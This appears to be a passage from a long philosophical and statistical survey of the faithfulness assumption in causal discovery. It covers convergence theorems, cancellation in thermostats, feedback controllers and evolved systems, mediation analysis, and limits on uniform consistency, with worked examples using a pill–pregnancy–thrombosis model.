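Lin and Zhang extend the result to any finite set of categorical variables (variables with finitely many values). They assume the Markov condition and independent observations from a single distribution, but make no simplicity assumption. A method now has to name a Markov equivalence class. Convergence is also more demanding, because with probability 1 the method must reach a sample size after which it never errs.

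They prove that some method converges to the truth almost everywhere, with adherent local uniformity, and on a maximal domain. They construct one with a test of conditional independence that László Györfi and Harro Walk published in 2012. They also prove that any method with the first two properties converges to the truth only where the true graph is Pearl-minimal, meaning that no other fitting graph entails all of its independences and more.

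The states fall into three groups:

| True graph | What the best methods do |
|---|---|
| Not Pearl-minimal | They all fail to converge to it |
| Pearl-minimal, and every other Pearl-minimal graph is equivalent to it | They all converge to it |
| Pearl-minimal, but so is some graph that is not equivalent to it | Some converge to it and others do not |

The 2022 proof by Lam and two colleagues implies that the group in the second row contains exactly the faithful states. Lin and Zhang had thought it included some unfaithful states too.

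The true pill graph belongs in the first row, so the best methods must delete the edge between pills and thrombosis, as the causal razor requires. The Nobel Prize example belongs in the last row. There the razor deletes the edge between intelligence and schooling, which every fitting graph needs, so a method that follows the razor reports a false graph whether the true one has four edges or five. Another method could report the four-edge graph and be right in one of these cases, while doing equally well everywhere else. The razor's domain of convergence is therefore not maximal, so the standard that supports the razor in the pill example rules it out here.

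Justifying full Faithfulness requires a further assumption, which Lin and Zhang call Quasi-faithfulness. It requires only that some graph, true or false, be faithful to the distribution. Researchers can test this because it concerns only the probabilities. If they add it to the Markov condition, the best methods converge to the truth in all faithful states and no others. The test cannot detect the cancellation in the pill example, because the false graph B → P ← T is faithful to the data.

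Lin and Zhang also prove that a method that draws on a reliable test of independence will, together with its test, almost surely end up accepting statements that jointly entail Faithfulness, given Quasi-faithfulness. This happens even in unfaithful populations, so such a program would eventually report that pills have no effect on thrombosis and never change its answer.

The theorem may not extend to all continuous variables. The proof that methods must fail outside Pearl-minimal states does not assume categorical variables, but the proof that a suitable method exists does. Lin and Zhang conjecture that the result holds for linear Gaussian systems. *Open Problem* (Lin 2025) reports that, for unrestricted continuous distributions, no method can converge to the truth about conditional independence in every case. It also conjectures that smoothness would not be enough to make convergence possible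 even almost everywhere. If so, the best achievable standard for such data would be lower than the one that supports the causal razor, and nobody yet knows what it would require.

### Changing one's mind as little as possible

Lin's theorem concerns variables that are independent, but a researcher with a finite sample knows only that she has found no association so far. An older argument, which Kevin Kelly has developed since the early 2000s, applies to her situation. In *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argue that by preferring simpler theories she will reach the truth with the fewest changes of mind.

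They describe inquiry as a search for effects, which may take arbitrarily long to appear but never disappear once found. In causal discovery, an effect is an association that earlier samples were too small to reveal. A theory's complexity depends on how many times nature could make a researcher change theories before she reached it. A method satisfies Ockham's razor if it names a theory only when that theory is the uniquely simplest one compatible with the effects found so far, and otherwise suspends judgement. A method is stalwart if it keeps a theory it has named for as long as that theory remains the simplest.

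Suppose that pregnancy (P) is found to be associated with both birth control pills (B) and thrombosis (T), but no association is found between pills and thrombosis. One researcher still reports the complete graph. If the association never appears, she must eventually switch to B → P ← T, or she would never find that graph if it were true. A faint association may then appear and make her switch back, so that she retracts her conclusion twice. A colleague who started with the simpler graph would retract only once in the same situation.

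The theorem generalizes this comparison. It covers methods that converge to the truth and never name a refuted theory. It assumes that each theory predicts its own set of effects and that the possible sequences of theories satisfy a technical condition. Among these methods, the ones that always follow Ockham's razor and are stalwart are exactly those for which no rival has a lower worst-case number of retractions at every level of complexity. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also prove that choosing theories at random brings no improvement.

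The researcher who guesses the complete graph may still be lucky. If the association appears the next day, she never has to retract anything, while her colleague retracts once. The argument shows only that she risks a longer detour. It also doesn't require anyone to delete an edge at a particular sample size, because suspending judgement also satisfies Ockham's razor.

When cancellation is exact, the complete pill graph and B → P ← T have the same effects, so counting retractions gives no reason to choose between them. Of the two convergence arguments, Kelly's therefore supports treating an association as absent until it appears, while Lin's supports deleting the edge if the association never appears.

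### Conclusions that flip

Even the best methods may have to reverse a causal conclusion many times. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012) prove this for linear Gaussian and discrete systems in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, assuming Faithfulness throughout.

A small change to the pill example produces such a reversal. Let the direct effect of pills on thrombosis be 0.22 instead of 0.20, with every variable scaled to variance 1. The correlation between pills and thrombosis is then 0.02 instead of zero. Suppose also that an inherited disorder, unrelated to pills and pregnancy, has an effect of 0.002 on thrombosis. The distribution is faithful, and with tests at the 5 per cent level PC will usually report the following:

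| Cases | Associations still undetected | Direction between pregnancy and thrombosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Pills and thrombosis, disorder and thrombosis | Thrombosis → pregnancy |
| 100,000 | Disorder and thrombosis | Undecided |
| 10,000,000 | None | Pregnancy → thrombosis |

The arrow that reverses has a true coefficient of 0.4, so it is not weak. PC reverses this arrow because it detects two much weaker associations elsewhere in the graph.

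The general proof relies on the fact that, however large the sample, a graph with an extra, sufficiently weak edge would have produced nearly the same data. A consistent method must converge to the simpler graph if that graph is true, so if the extra edge exists, the method will probably still output the simpler graph for a while. Adding one weak edge after another creates a series of such graphs. If k variables are not yet connected to anything else, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson can choose the edges so that any consistent method will, with high probability, retract its conclusion about a given arrow k times. The theorem also applies to methods that use the Bayesian information criterion or posterior probabilities.

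Kelly and Mayo-Wilson ran 100 trials at each of many sample sizes with PC, FCI, GES and CPC, a more cautious version of PC by Ramsey and colleagues. All four programs retracted a true arrow and later restored it. In between, PC, FCI and CPC reported the opposite direction. GES fully reversed the arrow only after a slight change to the coefficients.

PC and FCI also changed their answers one more time than necessary. At around 10,000 cases, some tests failed to reject independence about a third of the time. PC then inferred a collider and gave the arrow a direction, although an equally simple graph with the opposite direction fitted the data. CPC avoided this error because it checks further conditioning sets before inferring a collider. The retraction argument favours preferring simpler graphs in general, but it counts against drawing conclusions as quickly as PC does from a single missing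 association.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson base a justification for causal discovery on the flips, arguing that the best anyone can do is to reverse course no more than necessary. That is a good reason to choose one program over another, but a poor reason to trust what the program reports today. In the table above, a method that retracts as few times as possible would still be likely to report at 1,000 cases that thrombosis causes pregnancy.

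### Questions with a bounded chance of error

Flipping is avoidable in linear systems with non-Gaussian noise and no unmeasured common causes. In these systems the shape of the noise reveals the direction of an arrow, even without Faithfulness. Genin and Mayo-Wilson proved this result in 2020, and Genin (2021) describes it in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models*.

They call a question statistically decidable if, for any chosen limit on the chance of error, such as 5 per cent, some method converges to the right answer and stays within that limit at every sample size. The method may suspend judgement until the sample is large enough, however large that is. The direction of an edge is decidable if the researcher already knows that the edge exists.

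Whether the edge exists is not decidable. If there is no edge, a method that converges to the truth must become likely to report this at some sample size. At that sample size, it would be almost as likely to report no edge if there were a very weak one. A method can still ensure that the chance of a correct answer never falls by more than a chosen amount as the sample grows, which rules out flips. But the causal razor concerns whether an edge exists, so even in these favourable systems no method can guarantee a low rate of missed edges. If there may be unmeasured common causes, the direction of causation is no longer decidable either, and flips return even if Faithfulness holds.

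### Doubts about the ranking

Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, bases his argument on a view he calls achievabilist convergentism, which holds that an inference method is justified only if it achieves the highest achievable mode of convergence to the truth. He allows that some standards may be impossible to rank, or that there may be no single highest one.

The ranking within his table of nine modes is hard to dispute, because each mode includes everything that the lower ones require. The choice of standards in the table is easier to dispute. For example, the program that always reports the complete graph has a maximal domain, because every state of the collider graph has a counterpart in the cube with the same chances. As with the argument from zero volume, we can exclude this program only by judging separately for each graph what is negligible.

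Lin can give a simpler reason for doing so than the one in that argument. A researcher who asks which of two graphs is true should use a method that can return either answer. This seems right, and accepting it requires no opinion about how probable either graph is.

For the same reason, his conclusion does not establish how often the causal razor leads to error. Lin and Zhang chose a topological definition of "negligible" because it works well with local uniformity. A nowhere dense set can have positive probability, so a method could meet their standard and still be wrong about most of the systems a researcher studies.

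The argument also depends on which graphs the researcher considers possible. If she knows that thrombosis never causes pregnancy, she can rule out B → P ← T. Every remaining graph that fits the associations in the pill example has an edge between pills and thrombosis, so a method that converges to the truth must keep that edge. The theorem therefore supports the causal razor in this example only if she does not know which of pregnancy and thrombosis can cause the other.

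A further doubt is that Lin's standards count both a wrong answer and no answer simply as failures to converge. A cautious program could suspend judgement for as long as pills and thrombosis appeared to be independent. If the collider graph were true, the program would never find it, but it would never settle on a false graph either. William James described the aims of inquiry as believing truth and shunning error, and someone who cares more about shunning error could reasonably prefer the cautious program.

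Lin discusses the same choice about atoms. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared two estimates of Avogadro's number, one from the jittery motion of small particles in a fluid and one from how their density changes with height. Atomic theory implies that the two numbers are equal. They could also be equal by coincidence if there were no atoms, and no data could rule that out. Someone who stays agnostic forever avoids the risk of error but never learns that there are atoms. In Lin's simplified model, only methods that accept atomic theory while the estimates agree can converge to the truth almost everywhere, on a maximal domain, without ever retracting a true answer.

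Few people today would suspend judgement about atoms. But physicists knew of no mechanism that would make the two numbers agree if there were no atoms, whereas a drug's side effects may well offset each other. Suspending judgement about a missing edge also does little harm if a researcher can settle the matter later with an experiment.

### The long run and the present sample

Convergence alone does not limit what a method does with the data anyone will ever have. A program that achieves Lin's best mode of convergence would still achieve it if it were changed to answer at random until it had processed a million cases. Rudolf Carnap raised this objection in 1945 against Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, pointing out that infinitely many other rules converge just as Reichenbach's does.

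Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, replies that a standard can link the long run to the present. His example is the question of whether all ravens are black, assuming that any exception would eventually turn up. He adds a requirement of stability, under which a method must never drop a true answer once it has given it.

Suppose a method outputs "not all ravens are black" after ten black ravens. If every later raven is also black, the method must eventually switch to "all ravens are black", or it would not converge to the truth. But the first non-black raven might appear just after the switch. The method would then have dropped a true answer, so it is not stable. A method that is both convergent and stable therefore cannot output "not all" before a non-black raven has appeared, at any sample size.

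Strict stability is impossible with random samples, since an unlucky sample can always mislead. Lin points to a weaker version from Genin's work, which requires that the chance of a correct answer never drop by much as the sample grows. A researcher who reports an edge between pills and thrombosis before any association has appeared violates this requirement. If the edge exists but the association is extremely weak, she starts out right. But to converge to the truth, she must drop the edge once a large sample shows no association, and her chance of being right then falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

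This reply gives the causal razor some force in the short run, because it forbids drawing an edge that the data so far do not support. It does not establish how large a sample must be before an edge missing from the inferred graph is probably missing from the true one. If a doctor sees no association between a drug and an illness in 1,000 cases, the reply implies that she should not yet report an effect, but she still does not know how likely the drug is to be harmless.

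## The objection from regulated, evolved and designed systems

The defences so far treat exact cancellation as an unlikely accident, or as a rare case in which every good method has to fail. Critics of the causal razor reply that many systems cancel effects systematically. A central bank, an engineer or natural selection can keep a quantity steady by offsetting whatever disturbs it.

### Policies that aim at cancellation

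The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made this objection in 1999 and the economist Kevin Hoover in 2001. Steel (2006), in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*, quotes both at length. Cartwright argues that in machines, medicine and social policy "means are adjusted to ends". People who want something for its good effects, or who cannot get rid of it, look for ways to offset its bad effects, by planning or by trial and error. Hoover argues that economic policymakers try to bring about the very parameter values that are dismissed in the theorems as having measure zero. To the degree that policy succeeds, he writes, "such situations are common, not infinitely rare".

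*Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (Weinberger 2017) retells Steel's example of a city that improves its roads. Better roads let people drive faster, which would cause more fatal accidents, so the city hires police to enforce the speed limit. Police are expensive, so the city hires only as many as it needs to keep deaths at their old level. If it succeeds, road quality affects deaths through both driving speed and policing but has no association with deaths.

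Neither critic disputes that the parameter values at which causes cancel have zero volume, but, as Steel notes, both reject the further assumption that these values have zero probability. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (Andersen 2013) compares unfaithful systems with the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line would almost certainly be irrational, yet most of the numbers people use are rational, because people do not pick them at random.

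Steel explains the intuition behind the theorem with two children and a bathtub. If one child climbs out while another climbs in, the water level will almost certainly change, so if the level stays constant, we should infer that nobody changed places. This is a good inference for a bathtub, but it would be a bad one for a cistern with a float valve, which returns to the same level however much water people draw.

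### The thermostat

A heated house shows how a regulator defeats the causal razor. Let O be the outdoor influence on the room, H the heating and R the room temperature, all measured in degrees above or below their averages:

R = O + H + e

H = −O + d

Here d is the thermostat's error and e is everything else that affects the room, such as people and sunlight. O, d and e are independent. Substituting the second equation into the first gives R = d + e, so O drops out. The weather affects the room directly and through the heating, and the two effects cancel.

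Suppose that O has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and d and e have standard deviations of half a degree each. The correlations are then:

| Pair | Correlation outright | Correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor influence and heating | −0.995 | −0.998 |
| Heating and room temperature | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Outdoor influence and room temperature | 0 | 0.71 |

Heating raises the room temperature degree for degree, but the correlation between them is only 0.07, and it exists only because of the thermostat's error. With Gaussian noise and unlimited data, the PC algorithm deletes the edge between outdoor influence and room temperature and makes heating a collider. In the resulting graph, outdoor influence and room temperature both affect heating, and heating does not affect room temperature. With 1,000 independent readings and tests at the 5 per cent level, PC would also miss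 the association between heating and room temperature about four times in ten, and its graph would then usually show nothing affecting room temperature.

A more accurate thermostat weakens the associations further. If its error shrinks to a twentieth of a degree, the correlation between heating and room temperature falls to 0.001. The correlation between outdoor influence and room temperature, with heating held fixed, falls from 0.71 to 0.10. With no error, H equals −O and R equals e, so room temperature is independent of everything else in the data.

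Milton Friedman used the same comparison for monetary policy in a 2003 newspaper article, "The Fed's Thermostat". Inflation equals the growth of the money supply, plus the growth of velocity (how often each dollar changes hands), minus the growth of output. To keep prices steady, a central bank has to adjust money growth to offset changes in velocity and output. Friedman wrote that American prices since the mid-1980s looked like the temperature of a room where someone had installed a reasonably good thermostat.

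In the equations above, velocity and output correspond to the weather, money growth to the heating, and inflation to the room temperature. If the bank does its job well, money growth has almost no association with inflation, and an economist who applied the causal razor would wrongly conclude that printing money does not raise prices.

### Controllers that sense only the result

The thermostat in these equations responds to the weather, whereas real thermostats sense the temperature of the room. Kennaway shows that the objection to the causal razor holds despite this difference. A feedback controller compares the quantity it controls with a target and adjusts its output until the two match, without information about what caused the difference between them. A controller that worked by sensing disturbances would not counteract any disturbance it failed to sense.

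Kennaway simulated a simple controller of this kind for 1,000 seconds. Its output changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the target and the controlled quantity, which is the sum of the output and a randomly varying disturbance. The controller settles in about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance takes about a second to change appreciably. The correlations were:

| Pair | Directly connected? | Correlation |
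|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled quantity | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |

Because successive readings resemble each other, Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The strongest association is between the two variables with no direct connection. They influence each other only through a third variable, and neither correlates detectably with it.

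The connections do show up if one holds the right variable fixed, since the controlled quantity is exactly the sum of the output and the disturbance. But this requires measuring the whole disturbance. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the sum of the output and the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with the controlled quantity. The unmeasured part was about seven times as large as the variation that remained in the controlled quantity under control.

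This system has a causal cycle, because the output and the controlled quantity affect each other. PC assumes there are no cycles, so its theory does not cover such systems. But a researcher with data from a cell or an economy does not know in advance whether the system contains a controller.

Experiments can mislead here too. A candle placed near a thermostat cools the rest of the room, because the heating turns down. Someone who noticed this might mistakenly look for a sensor that detects candles. Kennaway advises treating a missing effect as a clue. If a disturbance ought to affect a quantity through a known mechanism but the quantity hardly changes, something is probably controlling it, and whatever else changes to oppose the disturbance may be the controller's output.

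### Balances that evolved

Andersen argues that evolution favours cancellation. Suppose the strengths of organisms' internal mechanisms once had a smooth distribution over all possible values. Organisms whose mechanisms failed to balance died early, so the survivors have strengths close to the balanced values, even if those values were improbable to begin with.

Andersen's example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the salinity of the water varies greatly with tides and seasons. A slug can close its mantle to stop exchanging water and ions with its surroundings, and two ion pumps in its muscle cells together keep the balance of sodium and potassium steady. She concludes that external and internal salinity are independent over the range in which the slugs live, although external salinity affects internal salinity in several ways. Pearl's argument from stability doesn't help here, because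 the independence persists when the salinity of the water changes.

The example is less clear-cut than she suggests. She quotes the biologists Berger and Kharazova, who write that the concentrations of both ions in the cells fall at low salinity and rise at high salinity. Salinity is therefore associated with each concentration, even if not with the balance between them. A researcher who measured the two concentrations separately would keep an edge that one who recorded only their ratio might delete. Natural selection also favors a balance only as exact as survival requires, so near-cancellation is likely but exact cancellation is doubtful.

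In genetics, cancellation has misled experimenters. Blocking the products of the gene *egfl7* severely damages the blood vessels of zebrafish embryos, yet fish with a disabling mutation in the gene look normal. In 2015 Andrea Rossi and colleagues found that other genes were more active in the mutants, and that some of these genes could repair the damage in embryos where the products of *egfl7* were blocked. The mutation both harms and protects the vessels, by different routes, much as the pill both raises and lowers the risk of thrombosis.

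To find out what such a gene does, a biologist has to disable the compensating genes too, or block the gene's products in a way that does not trigger compensation.

### How exact the balance has to be

Steel replies that aiming at cancellation isn't enough to produce it. The causal razor fails if both selection and homogeneity hold, where selection means that some process pushes the parameters towards values at which they cancel, and homogeneity means that nothing else makes them deviate randomly from those values. Steel argues that Cartwright and Hoover have shown at most that selection is common. He thinks homogeneity usually does not hold even approximately in biology and social science.

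How much this helps depends on how far the parameters stray from exact cancellation, as Weinberger points out. Suppose many cities try to offset the effect of better roads, and the remaining correlation between roads and deaths varies around zero from city to city. A study with 1,000 cases needs a correlation of about 0.062 in size to keep an edge. The true correlation exceeds this in more than half of the cities if the standard deviation between cities is 0.1, but in only about one in 500 if it is 0.02. Pooling the cities' data would hide the effect again, because the positive and negative correlations average out to zero.

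Steel's reply works well against Hoover's policymakers, who have crude instruments and poor information about the economy, but it is less effective against feedback. Houses differ in their insulation and boilers, so a fixed rule for heating would leave a different amount of the effect uncancelled in each. A thermostat corrects the temperature in each house separately, and Kennaway stresses that the pattern of correlations stays the same when the controller's parameters change. Feedback can therefore produce near-cancellation in a very mixed population.

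### Variables outside the triangle

Weinberger defends Faithfulness by asking what must be true for parameters to be coordinated. The strength of an effect depends on other variables. For example, the number of police determines how much speeding increases when roads improve. If two effects are coordinated, the variables that determine their strengths must be associated. By the Markov condition, one of those variables causes the other, they have a common cause, or the researcher has selected the cases by a common effect of both.

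In the road example, the dangers of speeding affect both deaths and how many police the city hires, so they are a common cause. Evolved systems involve a selected sample. Running warms the body but also causes sweating, which cools it. The two effects roughly cancel in the animals alive today because animals in which they did not cancel died out, so researchers study only the survivors. Standard assumptions already require researchers to include common causes and avoid selected samples, so Weinberger holds that these are not genuine counterexamples to Faithfulness.

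When the researcher includes the extra variable, the causal razor fails only if the effects cancel for every value of it. The city might have hired no extra police, and the thermostat might have been off. Suppose that in some houses the heating does not respond to the weather, so that H = d:

| Share of houses with the thermostat off | Correlation between outdoor influence and room temperature |
|---|---|
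| None | 0 |
| 5 per cent | 0.19 |
| 50 per cent | 0.69 |

Including even a few unregulated houses in the data restores a clear association. But a biologist cannot collect data on animals that died out long ago, and an economist cannot observe a central bank that ignored inflation if none did. Weinberger concedes that researchers often lack the variables they need, and says this may show that the other assumptions fail more often than people thought. That diagnosis seems fair, but the edge is still missing from the graph, whichever assumption failed.

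If no variable coordinates the parameters, any cancellation is a coincidence, but Weinberger warns that coincidences need not be improbable. Two coins that each land heads nine times in ten will usually both land heads, although nothing coordinates them. For such cases, Weinberger relies on arguments about explanation and prediction, similar to the arguments for simplicity, and accepts that they offer little consolation in a field where cancellation is known to be common.

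### Measuring more often

A regulated quantity moves a little before the regulator brings it back, so one might detect the effect by measuring quickly. Andersen gives the example of a process that recovers from a disturbance within 50 milliseconds. An instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds will miss the recovery, and the quantity will seem unaffected. If the quantity oscillates around its target, an instrument that samples at the same frequency will measure it at the same point of every cycle and record a constant.

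Such failures are only apparent, since the system itself need not contain an exact cancellation. Andersen argues that distinguishing apparent from real failures is little help to a researcher who does not yet know the causal graph, because choosing the right interval or disturbance requires knowing which variables are connected and how fast they respond.

Taking measurements too far apart can hide a cause even in a system without a regulator, such as a capacitor. The current through a capacitor is proportional to the rate at which the voltage changes, so voltage and current are uncorrelated over any period in which the voltage ends where it began. With a steadily repeating voltage, a plot of one against the other traces an ellipse, which makes the connection obvious. Kennaway instead used a voltage that varied smoothly at random and took readings too far apart for one to carry any information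 about the next. The plot was a shapeless cloud, and the readings had no association of any kind. Readings taken a moment apart would reveal the connection.

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, uses time scales to defend causal inference and no longer represents regulation as two cancelling routes. The example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning balls that regulates a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. A brief change in the engine's load affects its speed at the next moment, which affects its speed at the moment after, but a hundred steps later the speed has no association with the original change.

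The two ends of this chain are not directly connected, so deleting an edge between them would be correct. The edge form of the causal razor therefore still holds, and only the weak form fails. Weinberger questions whether even the weak form fails, because in a real sense a brief disturbance does not cause the engine's long-run speed. A model of the engine at rest and a model of it in motion can each be right for its own time scale.

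This answer works well for disturbances but is less helpful for the regulator's own output. A household that found no association between heating and warmth, and so turned off its heating for the winter, would be wrong about heating's long-run effect.

### Causes that hide without regulation

Critics often mention regulated systems alongside cases that work differently. The bell that rings when two fair coins match, for example, involves no cancelling routes. Cryptographers use this arrangement in the one-time pad, so its exact probability of one half is less artificial than it might seem. Each bit of the coded message is 1 if the original bit differs from the corresponding bit of a secret random key, and 0 if they are the same. The message is a cause of the coded text, but the two are independent as long as the key's bits are fair coin tosses. The designers want this independence because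 it prevents an eavesdropper from learning anything about the message.

Anyone who has the key can recover the association by holding the key fixed, but PC may never run that test. With two fair coins and the bell, every pair of variables is unconditionally independent, so PC deletes all three edges in its first round. Ramazi and Kalantari (2026), in *Structure Learning for Unfaithful Distributions*, call a group of causes like the two coins a minimal dependence set, because the effect depends on each of them only when the rest are held fixed. They report that PC and variants of it with weaker assumptions can miss such relations.

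The philosophy paper *When Dependence Disappears* argues that something similar happens in ecosystems and other systems whose behaviour depends on their current state. In its example, the number of predators affects prey growth in opposite ways during collapse and recovery. If the system spends equal time in each phase, predator numbers and prey growth may appear independent over the whole period. The paper stresses that this needs no fine-tuning, but equal time in the two phases is itself a balance. The paper also concedes that exact cancellation is relatively rare.

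Such a cause may also produce an association that a better test could find. If predators strongly raise prey growth in one phase and strongly lower it in the other, prey growth will vary more when there are many predators than when there are few. Predator numbers and prey growth are then uncorrelated but still associated, so the causal razor does not apply to them.

Deterministic relations, such as that between temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, can also hide causes. Bystrova (2026), in the lecture slides *Causal discovery*, gives the example of a variable that is the exact sum of two others. Suppose a couple's joint income affects the rent they pay. PC first deletes the edge between each salary and rent, because the salaries affect rent only through their total. It then deletes the edge between joint income and rent when it holds both salaries fixed, which also fixes their total,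 leaving rent unconnected to any other variable.

Steel finds such cases less troubling, because researchers mostly apply Faithfulness to noisy relations and can easily see when a variable is constant. This is reasonable for sums and unit conversions. But a very good regulator can make two variables almost deterministic functions of each other, as the thermostat does with weather and heating.

Medical treatment can also hide its own benefit when doctors give it to the sickest patients. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death in both mild and severe cases:

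| Group | Treated: deaths / patients | Untreated: deaths / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 / 400 | 40 / 100 |
| Mild cases | 10 / 200 | 50 / 500 |
| All | 90 / 600 | 90 / 600 |

Overall, 15 per cent of patients die with or without the drug. If the data include severity, a researcher can hold it fixed and see the benefit, although PC will delete the edge between treatment and death before it conditions on severity. If severity is missing, even FCI wrongly rules out both an effect of treatment on death and a common cause of the two. No mechanism like a thermostat keeps the two death rates equal here, and if doctors had been slightly more selective, the drug would have seemed harmful.

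### The overall association in mediation analysis

Psychologists have had a version of this dispute over mediation analysis, which asks whether one variable affects another through a third, the mediator. In 1986 Reuben Baron and David Kenny published a procedure that became standard. It required the researcher to show, among other things, that the cause was associated with the outcome overall. Without that association there seemed to be no effect to explain, so the procedure in practice applied the weak form of the causal razor.

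Critics pointed out that a direct effect and an indirect one can have opposite signs. By 1998, Kenny and two co-authors no longer treated the overall association as essential. In 2000, David MacKinnon and colleagues discussed such cases as "inconsistent mediation". In 2010, Xinshu Zhao, John Lynch and Qimei Chen argued that mediation should require only a nonzero indirect effect.

In 2012, Jeffrey Pollack, Eric VanEpps and Andrew Hayes published a survey of 262 entrepreneurs that measured economic stress, depressed mood and thoughts of giving up the business. Hayes later used it as an example in a textbook. Each extra point of stress was associated with 0.173 more points of depressed mood. With stress held fixed, each extra point of depressed mood was associated with 0.769 more points on the scale for thoughts of giving up.

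| Route from stress to thoughts of giving up | Estimated effect of one point of stress |
|---|---|
| Through depressed mood (0.173 × 0.769) | 0.133 |
| Direct | −0.077 |
| Total | 0.056 |

The total effect was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.3), so Baron and Kenny's procedure would have ended the analysis. The indirect effect was clearly different from zero but the direct effect was not, so the survey does not establish that two real effects partly cancelled. It shows only that an indirect effect can be detectable when the overall association is not.

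PC would give a different result on the same survey. The correlation between stress and thoughts of giving up was only 0.064, so PC would delete that edge and make depressed mood a collider, which implies that thinking about giving up makes entrepreneurs depressed. This may be partly true, since the survey measured everything at one time and cannot establish the direction of causation. But the result would depend on the absence of an association that a sample of 262 could easily have failed to detect.

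Requiring an overall association can greatly increase the sample needed to detect mediation, even when no effects cancel. Matthew Fritz and MacKinnon calculated in 2007 how many cases a researcher needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting mediation when each of the two links has a standardized strength of 0.14 and there is no direct effect. Testing the two links separately takes about 530 cases. Baron and Kenny's procedure takes 20,886 because it also requires detecting the overall association, which is the product of the two links, or about 0.02.

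## Weak associations in finite samples

Mediation researchers may need thousands of cases to detect an association that is the product of two weak links. A causal discovery program has the same difficulty when the paths from a cause to its effect almost cancel. The measure-zero theorems do not rule out this case, because they cover only exact cancellation. The remaining association may be too weak to detect in a sample of ordinary size, and the program then deletes the edge.

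### A small change to the pill example

In the linear pill example, the direct effect of pills (B) on thrombosis (T) was 0.20, which exactly cancelled the effect through pregnancy (P). Suppose it is 0.25 instead and every variable still has variance 1. The correlation between pills and thrombosis is then 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. The distribution is faithful, and with unlimited data PC would keep all three edges. With 500 cases, however, Fisher's z test at the 5 per cent level misses the association about 80 per cent of the time.

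| Direct effect of pills | Correlation of pills and thrombosis | Cases needed for an 80 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 780 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 3,100 |
| 0.22 | 0.02 | 19,600 |
| 0.21 | 0.01 | 78,500 |
| 0.20 | 0 | No number is enough |

If the pills did not affect pregnancy, a direct effect of 0.25 would produce a correlation of 0.25, and about 120 cases would be enough to detect it.

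The same 500 cases contain plenty of evidence that pills and thrombosis are connected. With pregnancy held fixed, their correlation is 0.23, which a test would almost always detect, but PC deletes the edge before it reaches that test. It therefore reports the false graph B → P ← T in about four samples out of five, as it does when the cancellation is exact. A search using the Bayesian information criterion would prefer this graph in about nine samples out of ten.

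If the researcher only wants to know the pill's overall effect, the mistake is arguably small, since giving everyone one more unit of the pill would raise thrombosis by only 0.05. But PC has also reversed the much stronger arrow from pregnancy to thrombosis.

Raising the significance level would make PC keep more edges, including more false ones. In their consistency proof, Kalisch and Bühlmann choose the level so that the cutoff for deleting an edge lies about halfway between zero and the weakest association in the system. If the weakest association is 0.05, a test with this cutoff misses it in about 24 per cent of samples of 500 cases, and a test of two independent variables fails to delete the edge between them in 58 per cent. With 10,000 cases, both error rates are about 1 per cent or lower.

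Knowing the order of events helps much more. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, by Caroline Uhler and three colleagues, uses a three-variable graph of the same shape as the pill graph. They point out that a researcher who knows the causal order only has to test whether each coefficient is zero, so she does not need to assume Faithfulness. In the pill example, she would test for an association between pills and thrombosis with pregnancy held fixed, and about 150 cases would give her an 80 per cent chance of finding the edge, compared with 3,100 for PC.

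### No sample size is enough for every system

A method is pointwise consistent if, in each possible system, its chance of error goes to zero as the data grow. It is uniformly consistent if one sample size keeps the chance of error below a chosen limit in all possible systems. Zhang and Spirtes (2012; first published in 2003) explain in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* that, under pointwise consistency alone, the sample size a researcher needs depends on the effect sizes she is trying to find out.

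Robins and Wasserman had already debated the reliability of causal discovery with Glymour, Spirtes and Richardson in the 1999 collection *Computation, Causation, and Discovery*. Robins and Wasserman argued that association cannot establish causation without background knowledge. They held that researchers in epidemiology can seldom give much probability to there being no unmeasured common causes. In their reply, Glymour and his colleagues defended the possibility of inferring causation without background knowledge.

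Members of both camps then worked together on *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003), which set out to resolve an apparent contradiction. Statisticians generally believed that non-randomised studies could not yield consistent estimates of causal effects if there might be unmeasured common causes, yet Spirtes and others had described procedures that were consistent even then. The two positions are compatible because these procedures are pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent. According to *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015), uniform consistency is impossible under the Markov condition and Faithfulness even when every common cause has been measured, unless the researcher also knows the time order.

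Causal conclusions flip for the same reason. Suppose that, at some sample size, a method is very likely to report B → P ← T when that graph is true. At the same sample size, it is almost as likely to report that graph when the complete graph is true and the direct effect of pills is close enough to 0.20. It then denies that pregnancy affects thrombosis, although the effect is 0.4. At any larger sample size, a direct effect even closer to 0.20 would cause the same error.

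The general proof relies on the same kind of closeness. For every distribution that fits one hypothesis about an effect, there is an arbitrarily similar distribution in which the effect differs by a fixed amount. Zhang and Spirtes allow a method to answer "no conclusion", so a method that always gives that answer is uniformly consistent. But no uniformly consistent test of whether an effect has a particular nonzero value can reach a definite answer in any system.

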